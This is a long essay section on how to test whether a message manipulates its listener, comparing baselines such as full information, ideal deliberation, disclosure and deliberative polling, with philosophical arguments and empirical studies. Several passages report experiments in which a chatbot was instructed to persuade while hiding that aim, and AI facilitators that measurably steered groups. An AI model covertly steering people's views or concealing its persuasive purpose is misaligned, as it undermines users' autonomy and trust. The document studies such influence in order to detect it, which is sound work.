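### What an informed person would want

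Philosophers have debated a more ambitious version of the same idea, that what is good for a person depends on what she would want with full information. The debate matters here because many speakers try to influence the listener's desires or choices, and an effect-based test then needs a baseline for those. Carroll and colleagues' omniscient user is one such baseline.

The theory starts from the idea that getting what you want is good for you. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, the philosopher David Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. To judge what is good for her, it seems better to ask what she would want if she knew the relevant facts.

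*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) shows that a person needs to know about more than one option, because she may be unaware of a better one. She must also be able to understand the information, and for some options she may have to know what the experience is like. Finally, she has to reason properly from her goals to the means of achieving them. An informed self who met all these requirements would have experiences and abilities that the person lacks, and may want things that would be no use to her. For example, a labourer's informed self might have learned to enjoy proving theorems, but the labourer might not enjoy it.

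Peter Railton solved this by treating the informed self as an adviser. The labourer's good is what his informed self would want him to want, given his actual situation. This also deals with an awkward case in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an online article by Muehlhauser and Williamson. Someone who wants to see a film would do well to look up when it starts. Her fully informed self already knows the time and so has no desire to look it up, but would advise her to do so.

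The baseline for a test of manipulation would then be the choice that the listener's informed self would advise. The critics mostly question whether such an adviser could exist and whether the listener has any reason to care what the adviser thinks.

One objection is that the order of learning matters. Order shouldn't affect ordinary beliefs, because someone who reasons correctly about probabilities reaches the same conclusions whatever order the evidence arrives in. But David Sobel argued in a 1994 paper that a person can properly judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias. A person who has been a monk and then a banker will probably judge the two lives differently from someone who was a banker first. If the person's judgment depends on the order, full information alone does not determine the baseline.

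Sobel considered an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. He thought this would fail too. Remembering a life from the outside can be very different from living it, and recovering so many lives at once might drive the adviser mad. He also worried that the adviser, used to far richer experiences, might conclude that the actual person would be better off dead.

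Connie Rosati went further and argued that a fully informed adviser may be impossible. Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, explains the difficulty by contrasting ways of life with ice cream flavours. You can compare liquorice with peach because tasting one doesn't change who you are. But fully appreciating a life of close attention to other people, or one of determined insensitivity, requires being a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that they would have no personality of their own on which to base a preference.

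According to *Against utilitarianism*, an online summary of the dispute, Don Loeb raised the more practical objection that learning enough would take a person lifetimes, and that the verdict on what was good for her might keep changing as she learned more. Limiting the information to the science of her own day would leave her less to learn, but what was good for her would then depend on when she happened to live.

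These objections are strong against a theory meant to define what is good for someone, since a definition has to work in every case, but weaker against a test, which only has to be right often enough to be useful. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply to knowing everything there is to know, and may not apply to knowing everything the person herself can know. *Against utilitarianism* also describes a reply by Stephen Campbell, who would let the adviser compare lives two at a time and accept some imprecision, as people do when they choose between ice creams.

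Muehlhauser and Williamson make a similar point about a proposal to build AI systems around what people would want if they knew more. They suggest simulating many informed versions of a person, developed along different paths, and letting them vote and bargain. No version has to live every life, so this avoids the problems of order and forgetting. But the versions might still decide that the actual person is better off dead, and none of them can compare all the lives from experience.

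How much these objections matter depends on what the speaker was trying to influence. To decide whether a salesman manipulated someone into buying a fund, we can probably just ask what she would have chosen if she had known the fees, the risks and the main alternatives. She can understand these without living other lives. The objections become serious when the influence is large and lasts for years, as when a recommender system gradually changes what someone enjoys or a religious group persuades her to join.

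### Whether the informed self is still her

Someone might also accept that an informed version of herself would want something and still not care. In Norlin's account of Rosati's argument, this informed adviser needs empathy to understand how the person's blunt remarks hurt her friends. If the person herself lacks empathy, the adviser's wishes may leave her unmoved, and she may reply that the adviser isn't really her.

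Rosati wasn't sure how far to press this. She allowed that the informed self could have authority over the actual person as long as it addresses the concerns that led that person to want advice. Beaulieu (1997) replied to her related argument that these theories tie people too closely to their current motives. He suggested counting people's ideals about what sort of person to be among those motives. A man who resents other people but wishes he didn't could then accept advice from a kinder version of himself.

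Shemmer illustrates the problem with a man whose informed self examines all the evidence and converts to a religion, although the evidence permits this without requiring it. The informed self now wants the man to convert too, but it seems unreasonable for the man to convert just because of that. Shemmer also asks what standard the informed self, as an adviser, should use to turn his own desires into advice. An adviser with a trained palate might want expensive wine for himself but not for someone who can't taste the difference. Deciding when to make such adjustments requires some idea of what is good for the person being advised, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. Telling the adviser to be benevolent has the same problem.

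A test of manipulation can avoid some of this circularity because it doesn't have to explain where all value comes from. It could take the listener's stated goals as given and depend only on whether better information would have changed her choice. But the test still gives no single answer if a missionary persuades the man to convert, and one of his possible informed selves would have converted while another would not.

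Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, thinks such disagreement is normal. In his example, a woman called Greenie wants health, good relationships and interesting work, and cares deeply about the environment. Her informed self might be a marine biologist, a banker who invests in green technology or a violent eco-terrorist. Each would be a coherent development of her current values, but the biologist and the terrorist would horrify each other. Horne would let the actual person judge between her possible informed selves, since her actual point of view is the only one she can really occupy.

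Letting the actual person choose among her informed selves works less well when she has spent a month talking to a recruiter for eco-terrorists. She may now choose the terrorist as her ideal self because of him, and his influence would pass the test because it succeeded so completely. It would be safer to ask her before the conversations which informed self she would want to be. But that would hold her to her earlier opinions whatever she learned, even if she learned good reasons to change her ideals. A compromise would be to accept any informed self she found tolerable beforehand, and to flag influence that takes her outside that range.

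### Questions of taste and value

The case for a full-information baseline is strongest when there are facts that don't depend on what the person believes or wants. *Against utilitarianism* quotes the philosopher David Enoch's example of a watch. Checking the battery makes sense because the watch is supposed to show a time that doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, whatever it showed would be correct, and there would be no reason to check. Similarly, better information about a boiler brings a tenant's beliefs closer to a fact that holds whatever she believes. But if wanting something is what makes it good for her, it is less clear why her informed wants should count for more than her present ones.

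Questions of taste are often partly factual. Someone who has never tried pineapple may be wrong about whether she would like it, and a friend who talks her into trying it probably helps her find out. But if she has tried pineapple many times, dislikes it, and comes to like it after a long advertising campaign, there may be no fact that makes her new taste more or less correct than her old one.

Political opinions usually depend on both facts and values. Whether someone supports a tax depends on how much it would raise and who would pay, but also on how much inequality they are willing to accept. The finding that information moved liberals and conservatives in opposite directions on the Bush tax cuts fits this, and suggests that learning more about a policy needn't bring people to the same answer. Some of the divergence, though, may come from the sources each side trusted.

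A researcher could therefore apply the full-information baseline only to the factual parts of the question. Suppose a chatbot raises a voter's support for the tax from 40% to 70%, and her estimates of how much revenue it would bring in and who would pay become more accurate. The chatbot passes on those parts. But the better estimates might account for only 10 of the 30 points, with the other 20 coming from an hour of making her feel guilty about her salary. Checking her beliefs about the tax would not reveal this, and the baseline can't be used to assess the guilt because there is no fact about how guilty she ought to feel.

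## Comparing with ideal deliberation

The ideal-deliberation baseline is the opinion a person would have reached by reasoning well. The voter whom a chatbot shamed about her salary may have had every relevant fact right and still reasoned badly from those facts to her opinion. A week later, she might decide that her salary had nothing to do with the merits of the tax.

The argument for this baseline is that manipulation wrongs people as reasoners. People who discover that someone manipulated them often mind even if they lost nothing by it, because the manipulator worked around their judgment instead of appealing to it. If that is the complaint, the natural standard is what they would have believed or chosen using their own judgment.

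This standard also applies to questions of value. Even if there is no fact about how guilty the voter ought to feel, there can be one about how guilty she would still feel after thinking it over. Two well-informed people may both reason well and still disagree about the tax because one cares more about equality, and both can meet the standard.

Write C for the conditions of the deliberation and b(C) for the belief, or degree of support, that the listener would end up with under them. The test flags the message when

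|q − b(C)| > τ

Most of the difficulty is in C.

### Two definitions turned into comparisons

The philosopher Anne Barnhill's definition of manipulation, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is already close to an effect-based test because it concerns what happens to the victim. She defines manipulating someone as influencing her directly so that she falls short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion, in ways that are typically or probably not in her self-interest. The idea of such ideals comes from Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996), which compares a manipulator to someone adjusting a victim's psychological levers. Noggle's own definition concerns what the manipulator attempts.

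To turn Barnhill's definition into a comparison, we can use the form of the test that has both a reference and a standard. For each belief, desire or emotion i, the reference is the listener's state without the message and the standard is the ideal. The test flags the message when, for some i,

d(qᵢ, sᵢ) − d(rᵢ, sᵢ) > τ

and the listener is also worse off than she would have been without it.

A researcher who measures only beliefs will miss part of what Barnhill had in mind. In Shakespeare's Othello, Iago tricks Othello into believing that his wife is unfaithful and works him into a murderous rage. If she had been unfaithful, Othello's belief would have been true, but his rage would still have been far from any sensible ideal. The comparison also leaves out Barnhill's word "directly", because it uses only the listener's final state, not how the listener got there. It leaves out "typically"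 as well. A trick that usually harms people counts as manipulation for Barnhill even when it happens to do someone good, but a test applied to one case at a time would not count it.

Philosophers also disagree about whose ideals count. Some use the influencer's own, so that manipulation means trying to give people attitudes that the influencer considers faulty. Others use objective ideals, and Barnhill suggests that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point. An effect-based test can't use the influencer's ideals, because it doesn't depend on the influencer's mental states. Ideal deliberation is a compromise between the listener's ideals and objective ones, since it starts from her own values but applies general standards of good reasoning.

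The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defines manipulation more by its process than by its result. *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016) calls a statement or action manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage or appeal to people's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". *Defining Manipulation* (2025) instead says that manipulation doesn't *respect* that capacity. Sunstein doesn't intend either version to cover every case.

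One possible baseline is what the listener would have chosen if the message had engaged her capacity for reflection. Comparing her actual choice with this baseline leaves out how she reached that choice. One of Sunstein's test cases is a government that puts frightening pictures of illness on cigarette packets. Suppose a smoker quits out of fright but would also have quit after calm reflection. Her choice matches the baseline, so the comparison doesn't count the pictures as manipulative, whether or not they engaged her reasoning.

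In *Manipulation*, Sunstein allows that a doctor might be justified in manipulating a patient for the sake of the patient's health. Under the comparison, though, the doctor hasn't manipulated the patient if the patient would have made the same choice after good deliberation. Sunstein's 2016 article objects to manipulation because it is an affront to people's autonomy and dignity, and because it may leave them with choices that serve the manipulator instead of themselves. Comparing choices captures the objection about welfare fairly well but hardly captures the one about dignity.

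A case from the philosopher Moti Gorin shows that the test's result can depend heavily on the conditions set for ideal deliberation. James will inherit a fortune if Jacques dies, and knows that Jacques thinks life would be meaningless if God did not exist. James gives Jacques rational arguments against God's existence. Jacques accepts them and kills himself, as James had hoped. If the arguments were good, Jacques's new belief about God may be what ideal deliberation would have produced. But longer reflection might also have made him doubt that life without God is meaningless, and then his decision to die would be very far from the baseline. If no amount of reflection would have raised that doubt, James's act does not count as manipulation under the test, although most people would probably still think it was.

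### Endorsement after disclosure

Jacques would presumably have reacted differently if someone had told him about the inheritance. This suggests a simpler version of the baseline, in which researchers tell the listener how and why the speaker influenced her, then ask whether she endorses that influence. They can do this with real people, without working out what a perfect reasoner would conclude.

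People can still respond to an influence they understand without endorsing it. The philosopher Alan Strudler considers an influence manipulative if it works only because its target is unaware of how it works. That condition covers subliminal advertising but not a teenager's nagging for a new phone, because the parent knows what is going on and gives in anyway. Asking whether the parent endorses the influence handles this case better, since the parent may well disapprove of the nagging.

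An influence can survive disclosure. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two randomised trials of a program that joined ten-minute group discussions of AI in healthcare and added arguments the group had not yet considered. Some groups knew the program only as "Alex", while others saw it labelled as an AI moderator or an AI participant. It broadened the range of arguments even when it was labelled as an AI. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build an honest moderator, but the labels told participants only what Alex was, which is much less than a full account of how it might affect them.

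A person's judgment of an influence can also depend on whether researchers ask before or after it has changed her. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would do the same to her regards the book as brainwashing before she reads it, but would regard it as an insight afterwards. More generally, Carlsmith argues that a process can easily produce people who approve of it. For example, someone who could brainwash a man into caring only about paperclips could probably also get him to say that the experience had shown him the truth.

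So a listener's endorsement afterward is weak evidence that she wasn't manipulated, as with the woman won over by a recruiter for eco-terrorists. It is much better evidence of manipulation if she objects afterward, since the influence could have changed her mind and didn't. Asking her beforehand has the opposite problem, because it holds her to her earlier opinions.

If she would accept the influence both before and after, there is little to object to. If she would refuse it before and accept it after, it can help to ask whether the persuasive process would have worked whatever its content, which Carlsmith, crediting Carl Shulman, suggests counts against it. An experimenter could have the chatbot use the same guilt-inducing routine to argue against the tax. If the routine moved people just as far against it, its effect probably had little to do with the merits of the tax. But Carlsmith notes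 that people also grow attached to whatever town they grew up in, and few would call that manipulation. This test also doesn't settle the case of the novel, because the novel works through its content.

### What the conditions have to specify

Anyone who wants to use ideal deliberation itself has to settle at least five things.

- **Starting evidence.** One of Sunstein's examples is a hotel that advertises rooms at $200 a night without mentioning $90 of compulsory fees. A guest could reflect on that advertisement for a week and never discover the fees. Good deliberation therefore needs some information from outside, and someone has to decide how much.
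- **Time.** An extra evening may be enough to notice a bad argument about a fund, while a choice of career may take years.
- **Company.** People who deliberate with others who share their views tend to become more extreme, a pattern that Sunstein calls the law of group polarization. They hear an unbalanced set of arguments, and they compare themselves with the people around them.
- **Permitted arguments.** The ideal deliberator either reads the egoist novel or doesn't.
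- **Fixed traits.** A woman may have a sadistic wish for a colleague to fail, and also wish she didn't have it. An ideal version of her could keep either wish, or both.

These choices can easily decide the result. Suppose the voter's support for the tax is 0.70 after the chatbot's appeal to guilt, the tolerance is 0.10, and we somehow know what her support would have been after each of four kinds of deliberation.

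| Conditions | Her support | Distance from 0.70 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evening alone with leaflets from both sides | 0.50 | 0.20 | flagged |
| A weekend with strangers of mixed views | 0.55 | 0.15 | flagged |
| A weekend with friends who share her politics | 0.75 | 0.05 | passes |
| A year studying public finance | 0.45 | 0.25 | flagged |

A defender of the chatbot would prefer the weekend with friends. Excluding that weekend seems right, but we can't exclude it because it leads to the wrong answer about the tax, since we were supposed to learn the right answer for her from the deliberation.

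### Whether there is a right set of conditions

Carlsmith challenges the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of her would value, and considers three ways to choose the idealization.

Ideal deliberation could be defined the same way for everyone, whatever their attitudes. Full information is the best candidate for such a definition, since a person who has it knows every fact. But if facts alone can't settle what to want, full information won't either. The idealized person still has to weigh her intuitions against her principles, and the facts give her no reason to do so in a calm mood rather than a passionate one. She may also become very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who urges him to fill the world with complicated patterns of light instead of happy puppies and can't explain why in terms he would understand.

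Ideal deliberation could instead be defined as deliberating in whatever way the person now considers best. But she may be torn about that too, or may favour a method that would keep her from correcting her current mistakes. This definition would also make her preferences about method immune to criticism, although people do sometimes give up a method of reasoning because they can't accept its conclusions.

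If her idealized attitudes decide, the account becomes circular, like telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to choose one using the best voting system. The idealization also seems to have no stopping point. If ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, it is hard to say why it shouldn't be a hundred copies or a billion years.

The best-known attempt to specify the conditions is *coherent extrapolated volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), a proposal that a very powerful AI system should aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. Each clause settles one of the choices above. "Knew more" concerns evidence. For example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but he would ask for box B if he knew the diamond was in that one. "Grown up further together" concerns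 company, since people develop their values around others.

The clause about the people we wish we were concerns traits, such as Fred's hatred of Steve. Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred, though he says it is to protect others. He believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and would be horrified by his plan if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count the killing as something Fred wants. This seems right in Fred's case, but it depends on giving his principles more authority than his hatred. Carlsmith asks why a wish about one's wishes should automatically override the others, when both are only wishes.

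The proposal also says that people's wishes should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". The person's own attitudes then settle the remaining choices, so Carlsmith's worries about those attitudes apply here too. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later description of the proposal, idealizes evidence and ability further by supposing that people know everything the AI knows and can think as fast as it does. This brings them closer to the galaxy-sized brain.

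So the choices probably have no uniquely right answer, at least where values are concerned. The difficulties that David Sobel, Rosati and Loeb raised for a fully informed adviser support the same conclusion. But some answers can still be wrong. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so a message that persuaded him to do so would lead him far from what they would choose. His essay also distinguishes a process that *defines* what is good for someone from one she would be happy to trust over her present self. A test of manipulation needs only the second, more modest kind.

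One way to use this is to choose several reasonable sets of conditions, C₁, C₂ and so on, and flag a message only if it leaves the listener far from every one of the results:

min_k |q − b(C_k)| > τ

In the voter's case, whether the chatbot passes depends on whether the list includes the weekend with like-minded friends. Without that weekend, the nearest result is 0.15 away, so the chatbot fails. People would still disagree about what belongs on the list, but they could see which entry they disagreed about.

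Yudkowsky also defines three measures that suit such a test. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, *muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. The person would readily agree with a short-distance wish once they heard the explanation, which is close to endorsement after disclosure.

When spread and muddle are too high, Yudkowsky wants a young AI system to stop and call a programmer instead of guessing. A manipulation test could likewise return no result if different runs of the same deliberation would lead the listener to very different conclusions.

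Distance matters most when the test lets a speaker move people any amount toward the standard. If the standard is distant enough, that rule would let a speaker convert Fred to opinions he now finds incomprehensible. Yudkowsky advises humans not to extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement is decisive. Yudkowsky also gives distant future selves much more power to object than to command. If they would probably hugely value cheesecake for reasons nobody now understands, that is a reason not to destroy cheesecakes, but not a reason to fill people's lives with them. By the same reasoning, a distant ideal is better used to warn people off a message they would regret than to excuse a speaker who pushes them toward that ideal.

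### Deliberative polling

*Deliberative polling*, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, comes closest to measuring b(C). Researchers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing papers, bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts, and survey them again. The aim is to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly.

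*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a large example called America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters spent a long weekend at a hotel in Dallas, and all but three stayed to the end. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in moderated groups of about 13. Before and after the event, they rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 people from the same survey panel answered the same questions but received no briefing papers and did not take part in discussions.

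Republicans and Democrats started far apart on 26 of the proposals, and moved closer together on 20 of these. The control group hardly changed. Average ratings for four of the 26 were as follows:

| Proposal | Republicans, before → after | Democrats, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.3 → 2.4 |
| Keep protection for people who entered illegally as children | 4.6 → 6.1 | 8.7 → 9.3 |
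| Expand oil and gas production | 7.0 → 6.5 | 3.9 → 3.2 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.5 → 3.0 | 8.1 → 7.9 |

A chatbot that moved Republicans from 7.1 to 5.0 on refugees would look very influential compared with no message, but it would leave them only 0.3 points from where the deliberative polling weekend left them. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses deliberative polls in this way, as a benchmark for how language models influence their users' views.

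The polls also suggest that deliberation and information are different baselines. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier studies that separated the two and found little or no change of opinion among people who only received the information. Those people may not have read it carefully, so the studies don't show what full information would do, but they do suggest that giving people a good leaflet is a poor substitute for having them discuss the issue for a weekend.

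The changes in policy views mostly didn't last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined the 26 ratings into a single score from liberal to conservative and measured it again ten months later. Participants had moved much of the way back, and the long-term effect relative to the control group seemed to disappear. According to an account on the website PolicyEd, participants' feelings about the other party had also mostly reverted.

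Fishkin and colleagues reply that this doesn't matter for a public consultation, which seeks people's judgment while the arguments are fresh. Afterwards memories fade, and people go back to their usual friends and news. This defence is reasonable if participants forgot the arguments, but not if they later heard good replies and changed their minds again, because then the later opinion would be better considered. Asking participants later which arguments they remembered, and which they now rejected, would help to show which had happened.

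Voting intentions differed long after the policy views had converged. A year after the event, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening", in which participants followed the campaign more closely and learned more about politics. But they estimate that the weekend's changes in policy views raised the probability of voting for Biden by only about 2 points, and their other measures of engagement had no significant effect on intentions to vote for him. Much of the gap remains unexplained. Almost any test that compared voting intentions against a no-message baseline would classify the weekend itself as manipulation.

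### Who steers the deliberation

A critic can reasonably suspect that the organisers of such an event determine its outcome, since they write the briefing papers, train the moderators and choose the questions. In Dallas, experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan committee vetted the papers, and the moderators were trained to hide their opinions. Participants gave their final ratings in confidential questionnaires, which reduced the pressure to go along with the group. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group.

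That figure is good evidence against clumsy steering, but people are least likely to notice the most skilful steering. A better check would use the random assignment of participants to groups. If moderators were pushing in different directions, the groups should have ended up further apart than chance would explain. This check would not detect a slant in the briefing papers, because every group read the same ones. To detect that, organisers would have to give different groups papers by different authors.

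Deliberation can also move people significantly in either direction depending on the issues selected, as Fishkin and colleagues acknowledge. Participants moved to the left on average in four of the five policy areas and to the right on the economy.

Software can at least make the moderation uniform. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes a Stanford platform that moderates groups automatically and hosted dozens of deliberations between 2018 and 2025. It calls group size perhaps the organiser's most defining choice. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) studied three large polls on this platform. One poll had no control group, so the researchers could not compare how its participants' opinions changed with how they would have changed without deliberation.

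Experiments with language models as moderators have had mixed results. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 1,475 people in 281 groups chose a city for an imaginary sporting event. Each member held only part of the information, so the group could identify the best city only by pooling it. Each group had either no facilitator, a single message encouraging members to share information, a human facilitator, or the language model GPT-4o as facilitator. The model got the least active members to contribute more, and groups shared more information. But neither the human nor the model significantly improved the final decision.

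This matters for the baseline because the task had a right answer, so the researchers could tell whether groups reached it. Better discussion wasn't enough to get them to it. With most political questions, nobody can tell whether a group's considered view is the one good reasoning would produce. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), an experiment with 414 people, found a similar shortfall in how well group members learned relevant information. A model that addressed the whole group did best at bringing out the right candidate's strengths, but two or more members learned all of them in only half of those groups.

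Participants' approval is also doubtful evidence that an AI moderator is neutral. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), people saw statements by the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, as more impartial than those of human mediators. But *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), which had groups of three divide money among charities, found that AI facilitators measurably steered the groups without significantly increasing agreement. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, though their average rating for feeling heard was 4.4 with one and 4.5 without.

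### The evaluator's values

This makes it easy to accuse an evaluator of putting their own values into the ideal. Suppose workers at a dangerous factory are deciding whether to strike after an organiser's speech has made them furious. An evaluator who thinks good deliberation is calm will ask what the workers would choose if they were calm. The organiser may reply that anger is part of understanding what the owners have done, and that a calm worker hasn't really taken it in. Using calm workers as the baseline therefore favours the owners to some extent.

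The usual reply is that every baseline depends on such a judgment. Comparing with silence requires deciding when a speaker had a duty to inform. Comparing with a neutral message requires deciding what that message says. The best-message baseline requires deciding which messages the speaker was entitled to send, and the full-information baseline requires deciding which facts are relevant. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay makes a related point, that even the apparently simple steps of idealization involve values.

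The reply is correct, but it doesn't make the baselines equally open to abuse. Critics can read a leaflet and point to the slanted sentence. Setting the conditions of an ideal deliberation involves more choices, and when the deliberation is only hypothetical, probably no one can check a forecast of its outcome. An evaluator who uses this baseline should therefore publish the conditions in advance, and preferably let people on opposing sides agree on them, as the Dallas organisers did with their briefing papers.

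Running the comparison both with and without the disputed trait would also help. If the workers would support the strike at about 0.80 either way, nobody has to decide whether anger belongs in good reasoning. If their support would be 0.80 with the anger and 0.30 without it, the evaluator should report both figures, because choosing one means judging how angry the workers ought to be.

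## How the baselines classify the same cases

To compare the five baselines fairly, we apply the same rule and tolerance to the same cases. Suppose the rule flags a message when |q − b| is more than 0.10, and that we know what each listener would have believed under every baseline. Under the ideal-deliberation baseline, the listener thinks carefully and checks whatever evidence a sensible person in their position could find.

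1. **Fire warning.** A woman's colleague shouts that there is a fire on the floor below, and there is. The neutral message is the usual alarm bell, which many people take for a drill.
2. **Selected truths.** A man selling a van truthfully mentions its worn tyres and noisy exhaust, but not its failing gearbox. The claim is that the van will need an expensive repair within a year, and the neutral message is a standard sales sheet.
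3. **Anecdote.** A charity tells a donor the moving and true story of a girl whose life a bed net saved. The claim is that the charity's nets will cut malaria deaths in a district next year, and the neutral message is a factsheet.
4. **Silence.** A walker sees a stranger picking poisonous mushrooms that he believes are safe, and says nothing. The neutral message is the park's sign about foraging.
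5. **Mass of data.** A householder asks a company whether it has contaminated her well, which it has. It sends her 900 pages of accurate readings, and she can't make sense of them. The neutral message is a one-page summary.
6. **Framing.** A surgeon tells a patient either that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die. The claim is that she would survive, and the neutral message is a leaflet with both figures.
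7. **Taste.** Over a year, a video feed gives a man a liking for talk shows. There is no claim to be right about, so the quantity is the probability that he picks a talk show over a film on a free evening. The neutral message is a random feed.

| Case | After the message | No message | Neutral message | Best message | Full information | Ideal deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fire warning | 0.97 | 0.02, flagged | 0.40, flagged | 0.98, passes | 1.00, passes | 0.95, passes |
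| 2. Selected truths | 0.35 | 0.20, flagged | 0.30, passes | 0.95, flagged | 0.95, flagged | 0.80, flagged |
| 3. Anecdote | 0.90 | 0.50, flagged | 0.75, flagged | 0.90, passes | 0.90, passes | 0.90, passes |
| 4. Silence | 0.05 | 0.05, passes | 0.40, flagged | 0.98, flagged | 1.00, flagged | 0.70, flagged |
| 5. Mass of data | 0.50 | 0.55, passes | 0.75, flagged | 0.95, flagged | 1.00, flagged | 0.90, flagged |
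| 6. Framing (either figure) | 0.90 | 0.70, flagged | 0.90, passes | 0.90, passes | 0.90, passes | 0.90, passes |
| 7. Taste | 0.70 | 0.25, flagged | 0.45, flagged | none | none | 0.30 to 0.75, no result |

The numbers are invented, but most verdicts don't depend on their exact values. Doubling the tolerance to 0.20 would change only three of the 32 verdicts, all from flagged to passing.

The no-message and neutral-message baselines classify four of the seven cases differently. The three standards agree on all of the first six cases, partly because each involves a question that a careful person could answer. They can easily disagree when the evidence is harder to get or when values matter more.

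### Useful news

Both baselines classify the fire warning as manipulative, though hardly anyone would call it that. The warning raised the listener's belief that the building was on fire from 0.02 to 0.97, the largest change in the table, and told her far more than the bell would have. It would pass the no-message test only if it left her at most 12% sure of the fire. The surgeon fails the same test for telling the patient the survival rate. A baseline that measures only the size of the change will count against any message that is both informative and surprising.

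People don't seem to judge manipulation by the size of the change. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults chat with a persuasive AI about a policy. The chatbot's instructions, the same for everyone, were to persuade with facts and hide that it was trying to persuade. One group saw no label, another saw a label saying they were talking to an AI, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its purpose.

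Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the instructions. If each person's earlier attitude is the baseline and the tolerance is 10 points, the chatbot fails in the first two groups and passes in the third. But participants who had seen the instructions agreed more strongly that the chatbot "tried to manipulate me" than the label group did, by 0.62 on a 7-point scale, even though the chatbot had less effect on their support.

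This is partly because the question asked what the chatbot had tried to do, and people had just read the answer in the instructions. The experiment is good evidence that people's ratings don't simply follow the size of the effect, but it doesn't show that effects have no influence on the ratings.

In *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025) found something similar with techniques instead of chatbots. They asked 164 UK adults to rate 40 techniques on a scale where 1 meant persuasion, 4 manipulation and 7 coercion. The ratings barely correlated with how well people thought the techniques would work on them (0.03), but correlated moderately with how harmful the techniques seemed (0.42).

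Participants imagined someone pressing them to do something that would benefit the persuader, such as handing over money or stealing from an employer. This may have made harm more prominent than in a case like the fire warning. The scale also places manipulation halfway between persuasion and coercion, so it cannot represent influence that is highly manipulative but not at all coercive.

### What the speaker leaves out

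The van seller fails against the no-message baseline. That seems the right verdict, but for the wrong reason, because his selected truths moved the buyer from 0.20 to 0.35, towards the correct answer. He would have passed if he had mentioned only the tyres and left her at 0.28. He passes against the sales-sheet baseline because sales sheets also contain little about gearboxes.

Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, call this technique of using true statements to create a false impression *paltering*. In their negotiation experiments, people who paltered thought it more ethical than lying, but their targets, once they learned the truth, judged the two about equally. The targets also judged paltering more harshly when it came in reply to a direct question.

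Francesca Gino is one of the paper's authors, and before relying on exact figures it is worth checking *Living #49*, Many Co-Authors' page on the origin of the paper's data. The result also differs somewhat from what Alempaki and colleagues found. Their survey participants rated a partial truth as less deceptive than a direct lie, but they were onlookers, and someone who has just bought the van may judge a partial truth more harshly.

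If people would ordinarily side with the buyer, the standards classify this case correctly and the neutral message does not. But no baseline in the table can account for whether she had asked about the gearbox. The seller might leave her at 0.35 whether he volunteers the remark about the tyres or uses it to dodge her question.

Silence is harder to classify. Four of the five baselines classify the walker's silence as manipulation, because each includes a warning or some checking that never took place. Most people would probably call him callous, not manipulative. Rogers and colleagues cite earlier research in which people considered passive deception more moral than active deception. As with the shop assistant who silently sold a useless supplement, the silence would seem worse if the walker were selling the man the mushrooms. But the probabilities could all be the same whether or not he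 was selling them, so none of the baselines distinguishes the two cases.

In the case of the 900 pages of data, the no-message baseline gives the wrong result because the householder's probability hardly moves. It falls only from 0.55 to 0.50, but she goes from being suspicious enough to have the well tested to giving up on finding out. A probability of 0.50 can mean that someone has no evidence, has evenly balanced evidence or is confused, and comparing probabilities doesn't distinguish between these. Asking whether she would still pay for a water test would detect the change.

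In *Beyond Belief* (2023), Keith Raymond Harris argues that disinformation often works like this. After Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was shot down over Ukraine in 2014, Russian outlets published several incompatible stories. According to the account Harris quotes, the aim was less to make people believe any one story than to leave them confused and passive. Those stories were false, but Harris thinks even entirely accurate content can be disinformation.

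The standards flag the company if "full information" means information the listener has understood. On a cruder reading, b is what she would believe after someone gave her every relevant fact. The company has already done this, so the baseline would be 0.50 and the company would pass with a distance of zero.

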